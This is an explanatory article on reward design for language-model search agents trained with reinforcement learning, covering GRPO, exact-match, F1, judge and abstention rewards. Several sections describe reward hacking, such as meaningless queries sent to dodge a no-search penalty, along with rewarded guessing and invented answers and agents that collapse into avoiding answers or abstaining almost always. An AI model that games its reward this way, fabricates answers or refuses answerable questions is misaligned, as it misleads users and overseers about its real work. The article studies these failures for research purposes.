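# Reward Design for Search Agents: Correct Answers, Unnecessary Searches and Reasoning Length

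## How a search agent learns from a reward

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers a question. Without a search engine, a language model can draw only on what is stored in its parameters, which stop changing when training ends. An older solution is a fixed pipeline, in which a program searches once with the user's question and gives the results to the model, which then answers. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish agents from pipelines by who decides the order of the steps. A pipeline's designer fixes the order in advance, while the model in an agent chooses as it goes whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

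Developers can teach these choices with worked examples, but good records of whole searches are expensive to collect, so many now use reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a question, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the reward can shape whether and when the model searches, how it phrases a query, and how it uses the results.

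### One question through the loop

Much of the later work builds on the method Jin, Zeng and colleagues presented in *Search-R1* (2025). Its prompt tells the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to put a query between two search tags if it lacks some knowledge, and to put its final answer between two answer tags. One example is the question "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" This is a two-hop question, because the agent has to identify the singer before it can look up her birthplace.

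The model begins with a line of reasoning and the query "Curious fragrance information". When the closing search tag appears, the program halts the model, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the top passages into the text. They identify Curious as a Britney Spears perfume. The model then searches for "Britney Spears birthplace" and receives a passage that contains the correct answer, McComb, Mississippi. It searches a third time, for the location of McComb, and reads about a town in Pike County before answering "McComb, Mississippi". Jin and colleagues interpret the extra search as self-verification, though its result did not change the answer. They also trained a model with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without a search engine. That model named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

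A trajectory is the complete record of such an attempt, including its reasoning, queries, passages and answer. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far.

The model wrote the reasoning, the three queries and the answer, while the search engine supplied the passages. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved text during training. They label each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from the search engine, then compute the update over the tokens labelled 1. The passages stay in the context, so the model's next words still depend on them, but the update doesn't train the model to reproduce them. *R-Search* (2025) gives a similar reason for masking, which is that retrieved text in the loss adds noise to the gradient and pulls training away from its objective. Masking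 raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.343 to 0.431 with a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.262 to 0.303 with a 3-billion-parameter model.

### From a reward to an update

Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, a single score per trajectory for the final answer. The score is 1 if the answer matches the reference string (exact match) and 0 otherwise, so the McComb trajectory receives 1. A process reward would instead score an intermediate step, for example by crediting the second query for retrieving the birthplace.

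A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question nearly every attempt earns it. Training needs a comparison, and the advantage supplies one: it measures how much better a trajectory or token did than its comparison group, and it sets the direction and size of the update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the version that most search agents now use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same question G times, and trajectory i with reward r_i receives the advantage

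$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote in trajectory i gets this same value.

Suppose the model attempts the perfume question five times and reaches McComb once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The successful trajectory gets (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. The update then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the success and lowers the probability of those it wrote in each failure, a quarter as strongly. To keep the update small, Search-R1's settings stop a token from contributing once its probability has moved more than 20 per cent in the intended direction since sampling. They also include a light penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

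The same arithmetic covers every possible group of five:

| Correct answers out of 5 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures count for more than common ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies the advantages on questions where nearly all attempts get the same result.

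When all attempts at a question earn the same reward, the policy gets no learning signal from that question. If all five trajectories fail, for example, each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the denominator so that the result is 0 and not an error. The penalty towards the reference model still applies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this and treats the all-failed group as the central case, because the policy has not yet produced a success to learn from.

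How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds and G is the number of attempts. With five attempts, 94 per cent of groups are mixed at p = 0.5, but only 23 per cent are at p = 0.05. Sixteen attempts would raise the latter figure to just 56 per cent. The hardest questions, from which an agent has most to learn, are therefore the most likely to be wasted. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) found that in reasoning tasks without search, with sixteen attempts per question, nearly 45 per cent of groups had no right answers early in training and about 35 per cent still had none at the end. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out the all-right and all-wrong groups and samples extra questions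 to replace them. Every group in the update then contributes to learning, but the computing time already used on the discarded attempts is still lost.

Two other algorithms appear often in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second trained model to compute the advantage. This model is usually about as large as the policy and predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, weights the tokens of a single trajectory by the reward that trajectory earned, so it needs neither a second model nor a group.

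The choice of algorithm matters when comparing results, because it can change scores as much as the choice of reward. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but that its reward collapsed in long runs. Starting from the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO averaged 0.431 and GRPO 0.350; at 3 billion, GRPO was slightly ahead, 0.312 to 0.303. Larger groups did worse in their 7-billion test, with averages of 0.410 for one attempt (which they treat as plain REINFORCE), 0.363 for three and 0.350 for five. *GlobalRAG* (2025) reports the opposite for a different system built on a 3-billion-parameter model, where going from one attempt to five added 5.7 points of exact match on one test set. The two results need not conflict, because Jin and colleagues scored the last usable checkpoint when a run collapsed, so an unstable setting may have had less training.

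### The usual set-up and test questions

The Search-R1 experiments use Qwen2.5, a family of open models, mainly in the versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains about 21 million passages of 100 words each, according to *SEEDS* (2026). A retriever called E5 turns the query and the passages into vectors and returns the three closest passages. The agent can take at most four actions, with up to 500 tokens per response. Training runs for 500 steps on one machine with eight GPUs. This modest amount of compute probably helps explain why so many groups have reused the setup.

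The training questions come from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article. The tests use seven question sets. NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA are single-hop, meaning one fact is usually enough to answer a question. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop. The best 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 across the seven sets, against 0.304 for a pipeline that retrieved documents without this training and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. The agent's scores ranged from 0.638 on TriviaQA to 0.196 on MuSiQue.

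This is still the standard experimental setup. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses the same training data and the same seven test sets. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) keeps the groups of five and the four search turns, and adds a bonus of 0.2 for a well-formed trajectory. *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent as its baseline.

Shared test conditions make results easy to compare, but they cover a narrow kind of question. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also ran a Search-R1 agent on harder material. The agent scored 0.459 on NQ and 0.484 on HotpotQA, but 0.036 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and 0.068 on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions depend on facts that are hard to find. Some of the drop on GAIA is probably due to the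 corpus, since the agent still had only the 2018 Wikipedia to search. Even so, good results on the seven usual sets show little more than that a reward works for short factual questions with short answers.

### What a reward has to balance

An agent in this loop can go wrong in several ways, and a cure for one often feeds another.

| Failure | What happens | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The agent has the evidence and still misses the reference answer | 0 |
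| Invented answer | The agent asserts something that no evidence supports | 0, or 1 if the guess is lucky |
| Needless search (over-search) | The agent looks up what the model already knows or has already retrieved | 1 if the answer is right |
| Missing search (under-search) | The agent answers without a search that it needed | 0, or 1 if the guess is lucky |
| Reasoning too long | The agent spends many tokens that do not affect the answer | 1 if the answer is right |
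| Reasoning cut off | The agent reaches a limit before it has answered | 0 |

Jin and colleagues print three failed trajectories that show how different the answers that receive a reward of 0 can be. In one, the agent was asked for the title of Weezer's debut album and retrieved a passage that calls the record self-titled and "often referred to as" The Blue Album. It answered "Weezer", which is arguably right, but the reward was 0 because the reference answer is "The Blue Album".

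In another case, the agent had to name the director of a film with Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in *Bonanza*. It correctly identified the actor as Ray Teal in its first query. It then sent the same query twice without finding the film, put Sam Peckinpah's name in another query although nothing in the printed passages pointed to him, and gave him as the answer. In the last case, the agent had to name the award for which the expanded version of a magazine article had been a finalist. It kept searching for the whole question at once, got the entry on the article each time, and never looked for the book that grew out of it. It answered "National Magazine Award", but the reference answer is the Pulitzer Prize.

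These trajectories need different corrections. The Weezer answer needs a more tolerant string comparison, the Peckinpah agent should have admitted that it did not know, and the award search needed a better query. The outcome reward depends only on the final string, so all three get 0 and the training algorithm cannot treat them differently. Tang and colleagues make the same complaint about evaluation, where a score for the answer alone does not distinguish between evidence that the agent retrieved but ignored and evidence that it never retrieved.

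The same problem occurs within a trajectory, because GRPO gives every step the same advantage. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this as a lack of step-level credit. In the worked group above, the pointless third search for McComb receives the same +2 as the query that found the birthplace. If the Peckinpah trajectory were one of the failures in a similar group, its sound first query would receive the same −0.5 as its invented ending.

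Averaging over many trajectories partly solves this problem. A query that tends to lead to right answers appears more often in successes than in failures, so its probability rises over time. This is how Search-R1 could learn to search without a reward for searching. The same mechanism can also discourage searching. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a search engine that returned random noise, and the agents learned to avoid searching.

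But after averaging, training only encourages or discourages behavior that changes the chance of a right answer. A needless search barely changes that chance, so the updates for and against it roughly cancel and training does not discourage it. If all five attempts reach McComb, some after two searches and some after four, every advantage is zero. The reward also encourages guessing. If the corpus does not contain the answer to a question, four trajectories might say so while the fifth guesses correctly. The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the guess receives an advantage of +2 and each admission of ignorance receives −0.5.

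## Scoring the final answer

Search-R1's exact-match reward gave 0 both to "Weezer", which was arguably right, and to an invented film director. Developers have tried several more tolerant comparisons with the reference answer, which might tell such cases apart. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the question "Who has defined function of management as POSDCORB?", using an acronym for the work of a chief executive, from planning to budgeting. The reference answer is "Luther Gulick", but an agent might answer "Luther H. Gulick".

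### Four scores for one answer

To compute exact match (EM), a program normalises both strings, typically by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and tests whether they are identical. Some questions have several accepted answers. Under the definition in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), matching any answer a* in the accepted set 𝒜 is enough:

$$R_{\mathrm{EM}}(a,\mathcal{A}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{norm}(a) = \mathrm{norm}(a^*) \text{ for some } a^* \in \mathcal{A} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

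The strings "luther h gulick" and "luther gulick" differ, so the sample answer earns 0.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the answer has p words, the reference has r words and they share c, then the formula in *ZeroSearch* (2025) amounts to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{p + r}$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). For example, a three-word answer that contains both words of a two-word reference has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.8.

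A format reward depends on whether the agent put its queries and answer between the right tags. Developers add it to one of the other scores. If a wrong but correctly tagged answer scores 0.2, the sample answer scores 0.2 because it fails exact match.

In model-as-judge scoring, a second language model takes the question, the reference and the agent's answer as input and grades the answer as correct or incorrect. A competent judge would accept the middle initial and give the answer a score of 1.

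The table adds some other possible answers, all well-formed except the missing one.

| Answer | EM | F1 | EM with format reward of 0.2 | Competent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luther Gulick | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Luther H. Gulick | 0 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Luther Gulick, who wrote about public administration | 0 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Luther Burbank | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Henri Fayol | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
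| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong answer "Luther Burbank", the name of a plant breeder, earns a higher F1 than the correct but wordy answer above it. F1 would also not have helped with the Weezer question, because "Weezer" and "The Blue Album" share no words.

F1 can provide a learning signal when exact match provides none. Suppose the reference answer is "Luther Gulick" and five attempts produce "Luther H. Gulick", "Luther Burbank" and three unrelated names. Under exact match, all five earn 0, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. Under F1, the rewards are 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.63, +0.72 and −0.78 for each of the other three. The update makes the correct name more probable, but also the wrong answer "Luther Burbank".

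F1 also rewards hedging. If an agent gives 1939 and 1941 each a 50% chance of being correct, answering with one year has an expected score of 0.5. If it writes both, one of its two words is certain to match the reference, and it scores 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. Exact match scores that answer 0. F1 training should therefore produce somewhat longer answers, and Xu and colleagues found a mean answer length of 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match over the first 250 training steps.

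*ZeroSearch*, by contrast, reports that exact-match training in its preliminary experiments led to very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one, so it uses F1 instead. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of exact match, since a single extra word reduces the score to 0. It would make more sense under cover exact match, which gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response.

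### Rewards for format and for finding the answer

Jin and colleagues left the format reward out of Search-R1 because their trained model already followed the required format. In a follow-up study, Jin and colleagues tested that choice. A right answer earned 1 if it followed the format and 1 − λ if it did not, while a wrong answer earned λ if it followed the format and 0 if it did not. With λ above 0.5, a wrong answer in the right format would earn more than a right answer in the wrong format. They set λ to 0.2 for the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models and 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter models.

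The table gives average exact match over the usual seven test sets, first without and then with the format reward. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has also been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, PPO | Base, GRPO | Instruct, PPO | Instruct, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
| 7B | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
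| 14B | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

The format reward raised the average score in five of six comparisons with base models, but in only three of six with instruct models. Jin and colleagues conclude that it consistently improves performance, especially for base models, but "consistently" is too strong. At 3 billion parameters, the gains came mostly from multi-hop questions. The base model trained with PPO rose from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle, a multi-hop benchmark, but only from 0.406 to 0.428 on Natural Questions. A malformed query never reaches the search engine, so a model that hasn't learned to use the tags correctly probably loses the most on questions that need several searches.

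They also found that a larger λ sped up training, but too large a value made the model overfit to the format. Under GRPO, the format reward no longer affects the standardised rewards once every attempt in a group is well-formed. For example, a group with one right answer earns 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which standardise to +2 for the right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one, the same as without the format reward. This may be why *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a format reward had almost no effect on training a 7-billion-parameter instruct model.

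The follow-up study also tried a reward for retrieving the answer. If the agent answered wrongly in the right format, but the reference string appeared in the retrieved passages, it earned an extra 0.1. This was meant to credit a good query when the agent misread the results. The average score fell from 0.389 to 0.340 for the 3-billion-parameter base model with PPO, from 0.434 to 0.419 for the 7-billion model with PPO, and from 0.420 to 0.410 for the 7-billion model with GRPO. Only the 3-billion model with GRPO improved, from 0.382 to 0.385, and larger bonuses hurt performance more.

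Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already trains the model to write good queries, and that the string test may constrain the search too much. The test is crude. A reference answer such as "2" appears in many irrelevant passages, and in a two-hop question about a singer's birthplace, a passage that identifies the singer but does not say where she was born gets no bonus. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this bonus than against rewarding retrieval in general.

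### How F1 training taught an agent not to answer

By 2026 many developers had switched from exact match to F1 as the reward. Xu and colleagues tested whether this was an improvement. They kept the Search-R1 data, retriever and test sets, trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO for 600 steps, and changed only the reward. Their prompt did not ask the model to reason before each action. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.422 exact match after exact-match training and 0.391 after F1 training. The F1-trained agent also scored lower on F1.

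| Training reward | 7B, tested by EM | 7B, tested by F1 | 3B, tested by EM | 3B, tested by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| F1+ (repaired) | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

A likely cause was visible in the training records. At certain moments the overall score dropped sharply, along with the share of questions the agent answered at all. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same, so the score fell because the agent was answering fewer questions. Xu and colleagues call this failure answer avoidance. They explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earned 0, so the reward did not discourage the agent from giving up before it reached an answer.

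Their repair, F1+, subtracts a small amount for each missing action:

$$R_{F1+} = F_1 - 0.1\,[\text{no search}] - 0.1\,[\text{no answer}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. After a search, a wrong answer earns 0 and giving no answer earns −0.1. An agent that neither searches nor answers earns −0.2. These penalties matter most on hard questions, even though they are small compared with the maximum reward of 1. If four attempts in a GRPO group are wrong and the fifth gives no answer, the wrong answers get an advantage of +0.5 and the missing one gets −2. Xu and colleagues used PPO in this experiment, so their advantages would differ. An agent that writes "I don't know" between the answer tags avoids the penalty for not answering but still earns 0, so F1+ does not reward abstention.

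F1+ training stabilised both models. The 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.429, which is 0.007 higher than with exact match, and did better on five of the seven test sets. The 3-billion-parameter agent did better with F1+ on all seven. The 0.007 lead is weak evidence that F1+ is better than exact match, especially since Xu and colleagues' reproduction of Search-R1 scored 0.403, compared with 0.431 in the original paper. The recovery from 0.391 to 0.429 is more convincing because the answer rate also stopped collapsing.

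However, this explanation of the collapse is incomplete. Exact match also gives 0 to both missing and wrong answers, yet training with it did not collapse. If anything, F1 should encourage answering more than exact match does, because many wrong answers earn partial credit.

Other experiments have found that F1 is the better reward even without the repair. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match, cover exact match and F1 as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter base model. F1 gave the best results on three multi-hop test sets, with an average score up to 52.6 per cent higher than with exact match. The method also used a strict format reward, which may have kept the agent answering.

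Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran a more careful comparison on a much smaller model with 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO on MuSiQue, comparing three rewards: exact match, plain F1, and F1 with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers that share no word with the reference. They ran each reward with three random seeds. At equal training length, exact match was the worst reward for every seed, even when they scored the agents by exact match. Plain F1 did not cause answer avoidance, though it had no format term to prevent it.

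A weak model rarely matches the reference exactly, so under exact match every answer in many of its groups scores zero. Partial credit should help such a model most, which fits the result at 0.8 billion parameters but not the one at 3 billion, where Xu and colleagues found plain F1 slightly worse. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that F1 does worse than exact match only when the model starts avoiding answers, and that nobody yet knows what causes this. Given that uncertainty, a small penalty for a missing answer is a low-risk precaution.

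### Does a penalty for not searching invite reward hacking?

The other penalty in F1+ is riskier because it would be easy to exploit through reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Any query removes the penalty. An agent that can answer correctly from memory gets a reward of 0.9 if it does so without searching, and 1 if it first sends a meaningless query. A second query doesn't raise the reward further, which limits the waste.

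Xu and colleagues acknowledge the risk and point out that F1+ improved the scores. But accuracy can improve even if agents run needless searches to avoid the penalty, because such searches rarely spoil an answer the model already knows. A direct test would compare the number and content of queries with and without the penalty, on questions the model can answer from memory. Xu and colleagues report search counts only for agents trained with exact match. The 7-billion-parameter agents averaged between 1.35 and 1.97 searches per question, depending on the algorithm, and the 3-billion-parameter agents always searched exactly once. Agents that search this regularly would seldom incur the penalty for not searching, so it probably had little effect, good or bad. Xu and colleagues did not test the two penalties separately, and the penalty for a missing answer may account for all of the improvement.

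Some designers instead pay for searching only if the answer earns something. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.1 to the F1 score if the agent searched and its F1 is above 0. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for long searches in which the agent may have to try many keywords, multiplies the bonus by the accuracy reward:

$$R_{\text{effort}} = \min(0.005\,N_{\text{tool}},\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

The accuracy reward for a fully correct answer is 0.9. The bonus grows with the number of tool calls, N, up to a maximum of 0.135 at 30 calls.

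Under this rule, extra searches don't raise the reward when the answer earns no credit, but they still can when the answer is right. Suppose all five attempts in a group are right, four after two search calls and one after four. Their rewards are 0.909 and 0.918. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the attempt with more searches gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5. These are the same advantages as when one answer is right and four are wrong. A small search bonus can therefore dominate training on easy questions.

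### A language model as judge

A more basic weakness of string comparison is that it measures spelling rather than meaning. Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a language model's judgement on 1,176 answers and collected the errors. F1 gave 0.67 to an answer that dated a composer's birth to 3 June 1943 instead of 2 June. It gave 0 to "56,000" because the reference was "56000", and 0 to "Autocrat" as the answer to who makes decisions in an autocracy, because the reference was "one person". A better normaliser could remove the comma, but it could not match "Autocrat" to "one person".

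Wan and colleagues then trained agents with a judge in place of F1. The agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the live web through Google, and could have a tool read whole pages. Training used GRPO, with eight attempts at each of 64 questions per step. The training judge was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger model at five times the price, graded the agents' test answers. The test questions came from ten sets, including GAIA, BrowseComp and the usual seven. Over three runs per reward, the agents trained with the cheaper judge did clearly better than those trained with F1. GPT-5-Nano, which was cheaper still, worked about as well as the training judge.

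Wan and colleagues show the gap between the judge and F1 only as a plotted curve. Their main improvement, from 61.40 to 71.07 per cent of test questions answered correctly, also reflects a new training algorithm, a cleaner and harder set of training questions, and a rule that lets the agent recover from errors during testing. The recovery rule alone added 1.2 points.

The cheap judge was good enough because it had the easy task of deciding whether a short answer meant the same thing as a reference answer. It agreed with the stronger judge in 97.62 per cent of cases. Wan and colleagues checked the 28 disagreements by hand and found the cheap judge wrong in 15 and the stronger one wrong in 13. These figures do not apply to long reports or to questions with many good answers, for which a judge needs detailed criteria.

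The high agreement also biases the comparison toward the cheap judge, because agents trained with it were practically training on the test score, while the F1 agents were not. This matters less if the test score is accurate, and a manual check of 100 test judgements found strong agreement with them. The experiment is good evidence that a judge beats F1 for short answers, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. It also weakens the argument that learned reward models cost too much, which was one reason Jin and colleagues avoided them in Search-R1. Their other reason was that large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward, and 320 training steps are too few to rule this out.

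A judge cannot make up for a bad reference answer. Xu and colleagues show a trajectory for a question asking when the first *Curious George* book came out. The reference answer is 1939, but the retrieved passage calls the 1941 book the first in the series. An agent that answered 1941 based on this passage would score 0 on exact match and F1, and probably also with a judge that had to follow the reference. Such cases may be common. When Wan and colleagues had a stronger model screen their training questions for ambiguity and for wrong or incomplete references, it rejected 62 per cent of them.

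### Right answers without evidence

The opposite error is to reward a correct answer that the agent did not find by searching. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often this could occur. They checked whether the 2018 Wikipedia corpus that most search agents train on contains the documents marked as supporting each answer in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The corpus lacked 295,331 of these documents. It also lacked evidence needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions in their training set.

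When Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with exact match and eight attempts per question, it answered 1,697 of these 3,321 questions correctly at least once. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so the questions would have been harmless if the model had never answered them correctly.

| Result over eight attempts | Questions | Effect under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
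| Never right | 1,624 | None |
| Sometimes right | 866 | Update towards the right attempts |
| Always right | 831 | None |

The 866 questions in the middle row make up almost 10 per cent of the training set. If one attempt in eight is right, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, which also reinforces any of its queries that found nothing useful. The agent may have recalled the answer from its parameters or guessed. Eight random guesses at a yes-or-no question include at least one right answer 99.6 per cent of the time. The agent may sometimes have found the fact in a passage that the annotators had not marked, so some of the 866 may not be false signals. Zhao and colleagues claim only that these updates may largely reflect guesses from memory.

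To measure the damage, they added the missing documents to the corpus and trained agents again, using exact match and three methods that give credit to individual steps. When tested on the repaired corpus, agents trained on it scored 2 to 6 points higher than those trained on the old one. The exact-match agent scored 49.49 instead of 43.69. This effect was larger than the differences between the training methods, and it changed their ranking. When the agents were tested on the old corpus, the effect of training on the repaired one was less consistent, ranging from a slight loss to a gain of about 4 points.

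To isolate the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,321 unanswerable questions from the training set and trained on each corpus again. The two versions of each agent now differed by about 1 point at most, so the damage came from those questions, not from another difference between the corpora. The exact-match agent scored about 46 with either corpus. On the old corpus, it did better when trained on the 5,679 answerable questions than on all 9,000, so filtering the training questions is an easy remedy for anyone who cannot repair the corpus.

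A judge would not have prevented these false rewards, because it would have graded the same correct answers. F1 and a format reward would not have prevented them either. All of these scores also count a response that admits the evidence is missing as a wrong answer.

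## Invented answers and the choice to abstain

An exact-match reward encourages guessing, however small the chance of success. A guess with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p, while abstaining (declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient) always earns 0.

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured the effect by hiding the passages that contained the answers and telling the model that it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47 per cent of these questions before training, but on only 3 to 14 per cent, depending on the random seed, after at most 100 steps of the Search-R1 recipe. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop, from 19 to under 4 per cent, between an untrained model and a search agent built from it. The agent answered more questions correctly than the untrained model (51 per cent, up from 41), but it also answered more wrongly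 (45 per cent, up from 40). This comparison used only 80 questions.

### The break-even rule

The obvious fix is to give abstention a reward r between 0 and 1. Answering still has an expected reward of p, the agent's chance of being right, so the agent should answer only when p is greater than r. With r = 0.2, for example, it should abstain when p is below 0.2.

Developers can instead leave abstention at 0 and subtract λ for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is then p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

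$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Reward for abstaining, if a wrong answer earns 0 | Penalty for a wrong answer, if abstaining earns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 4 |

Adding λ to every score and dividing by 1 + λ turns the penalty version into the abstention-reward version. GRPO standardises the rewards, so it produces the same advantages from both.

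*TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be correct. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable abstention reward r, which changes this threshold to (r + 1)/2. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which is about reasoning models rather than search agents, also treats a fixed abstention reward as a setting that controls how often the model abstains.

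The rule specifies what an agent should do if it knows its own chance of being right. Yang and colleagues point out that the rule does not guarantee that training will produce an agent with accurate estimates of that chance. A search agent can also search again, which may raise p enough to make an answer worthwhile.

### How a reward of 0.05 stopped an agent from answering

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested fixed abstention rewards on a search agent built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 5,000 multi-hop questions, with 16 attempts at each question and up to 20 turns per attempt. The agent could abstain by answering "not enough information". A language model judged the answers. Some runs started directly from the instruct model. Others had a warm start, in which the model first trained on 5,000 successful trajectories from a stronger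 model.

Without a warm start or an abstention reward, the agent answered 49.3 per cent of the test questions correctly and abstained on 1.7 per cent. With an abstention reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9 per cent and answered none correctly, although that reward should have made it abstain only when its chance of being right was below 5 per cent.

A proof by Yang and colleagues suggests why. When a group of attempts contains abstentions and wrong answers but no right ones, the size of the abstention reward cancels out of GRPO's advantages. If k of the G attempts abstain, each abstention gets an advantage of +√((G − k)/k) and each wrong answer gets −√(k/(G − k)). With one abstention and four wrong answers, the advantages are +2 and −0.5, whether abstaining earns 0.05 or 0.9. A single right answer among four wrong ones would also get +2.

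When every attempt in a group fails, the agent learns nothing under the 1-or-0 reward, but with any positive abstention reward it learns to abstain. An untrained agent fails often, so this happens many times before it has learned to search well. Once it abstains in all sixteen attempts, the rewards are equal again and training does not move it back towards answering. *KARL* (2026) describes the same "abstention trap" early in training with the +1, 0 and −1 rewards.

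Yang and colleagues saw a milder version in their own training. They set λ to 0.1, for a break-even point of 9 per cent, but within 50 steps the agent was abstaining on 61 to 79 per cent of answerable questions. To correct this, they subtract the group mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation. One abstention alongside four wrong answers then gets an advantage of +0.08, and one right answer alongside four wrong ones gets +0.88. UCPO, another method covered in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, sets all advantages in a group to zero unless the group contains both a right and a wrong answer.

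A warm start also prevented the total collapse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, probably because the agent began with more right answers to compare against. With the warm start, fixed rewards improved precision, the share of given answers that were right, but reduced accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A reward of 0.2 raised precision from 0.559 to 0.649 and cut accuracy from 0.552 to 0.488. With a reward of 0.8, precision was 0.747 and accuracy 0.426. If the agent had followed the break-even rule exactly, its precision at that reward would have been above 0.8, so it was overestimating its chances of being right on at least some questions.

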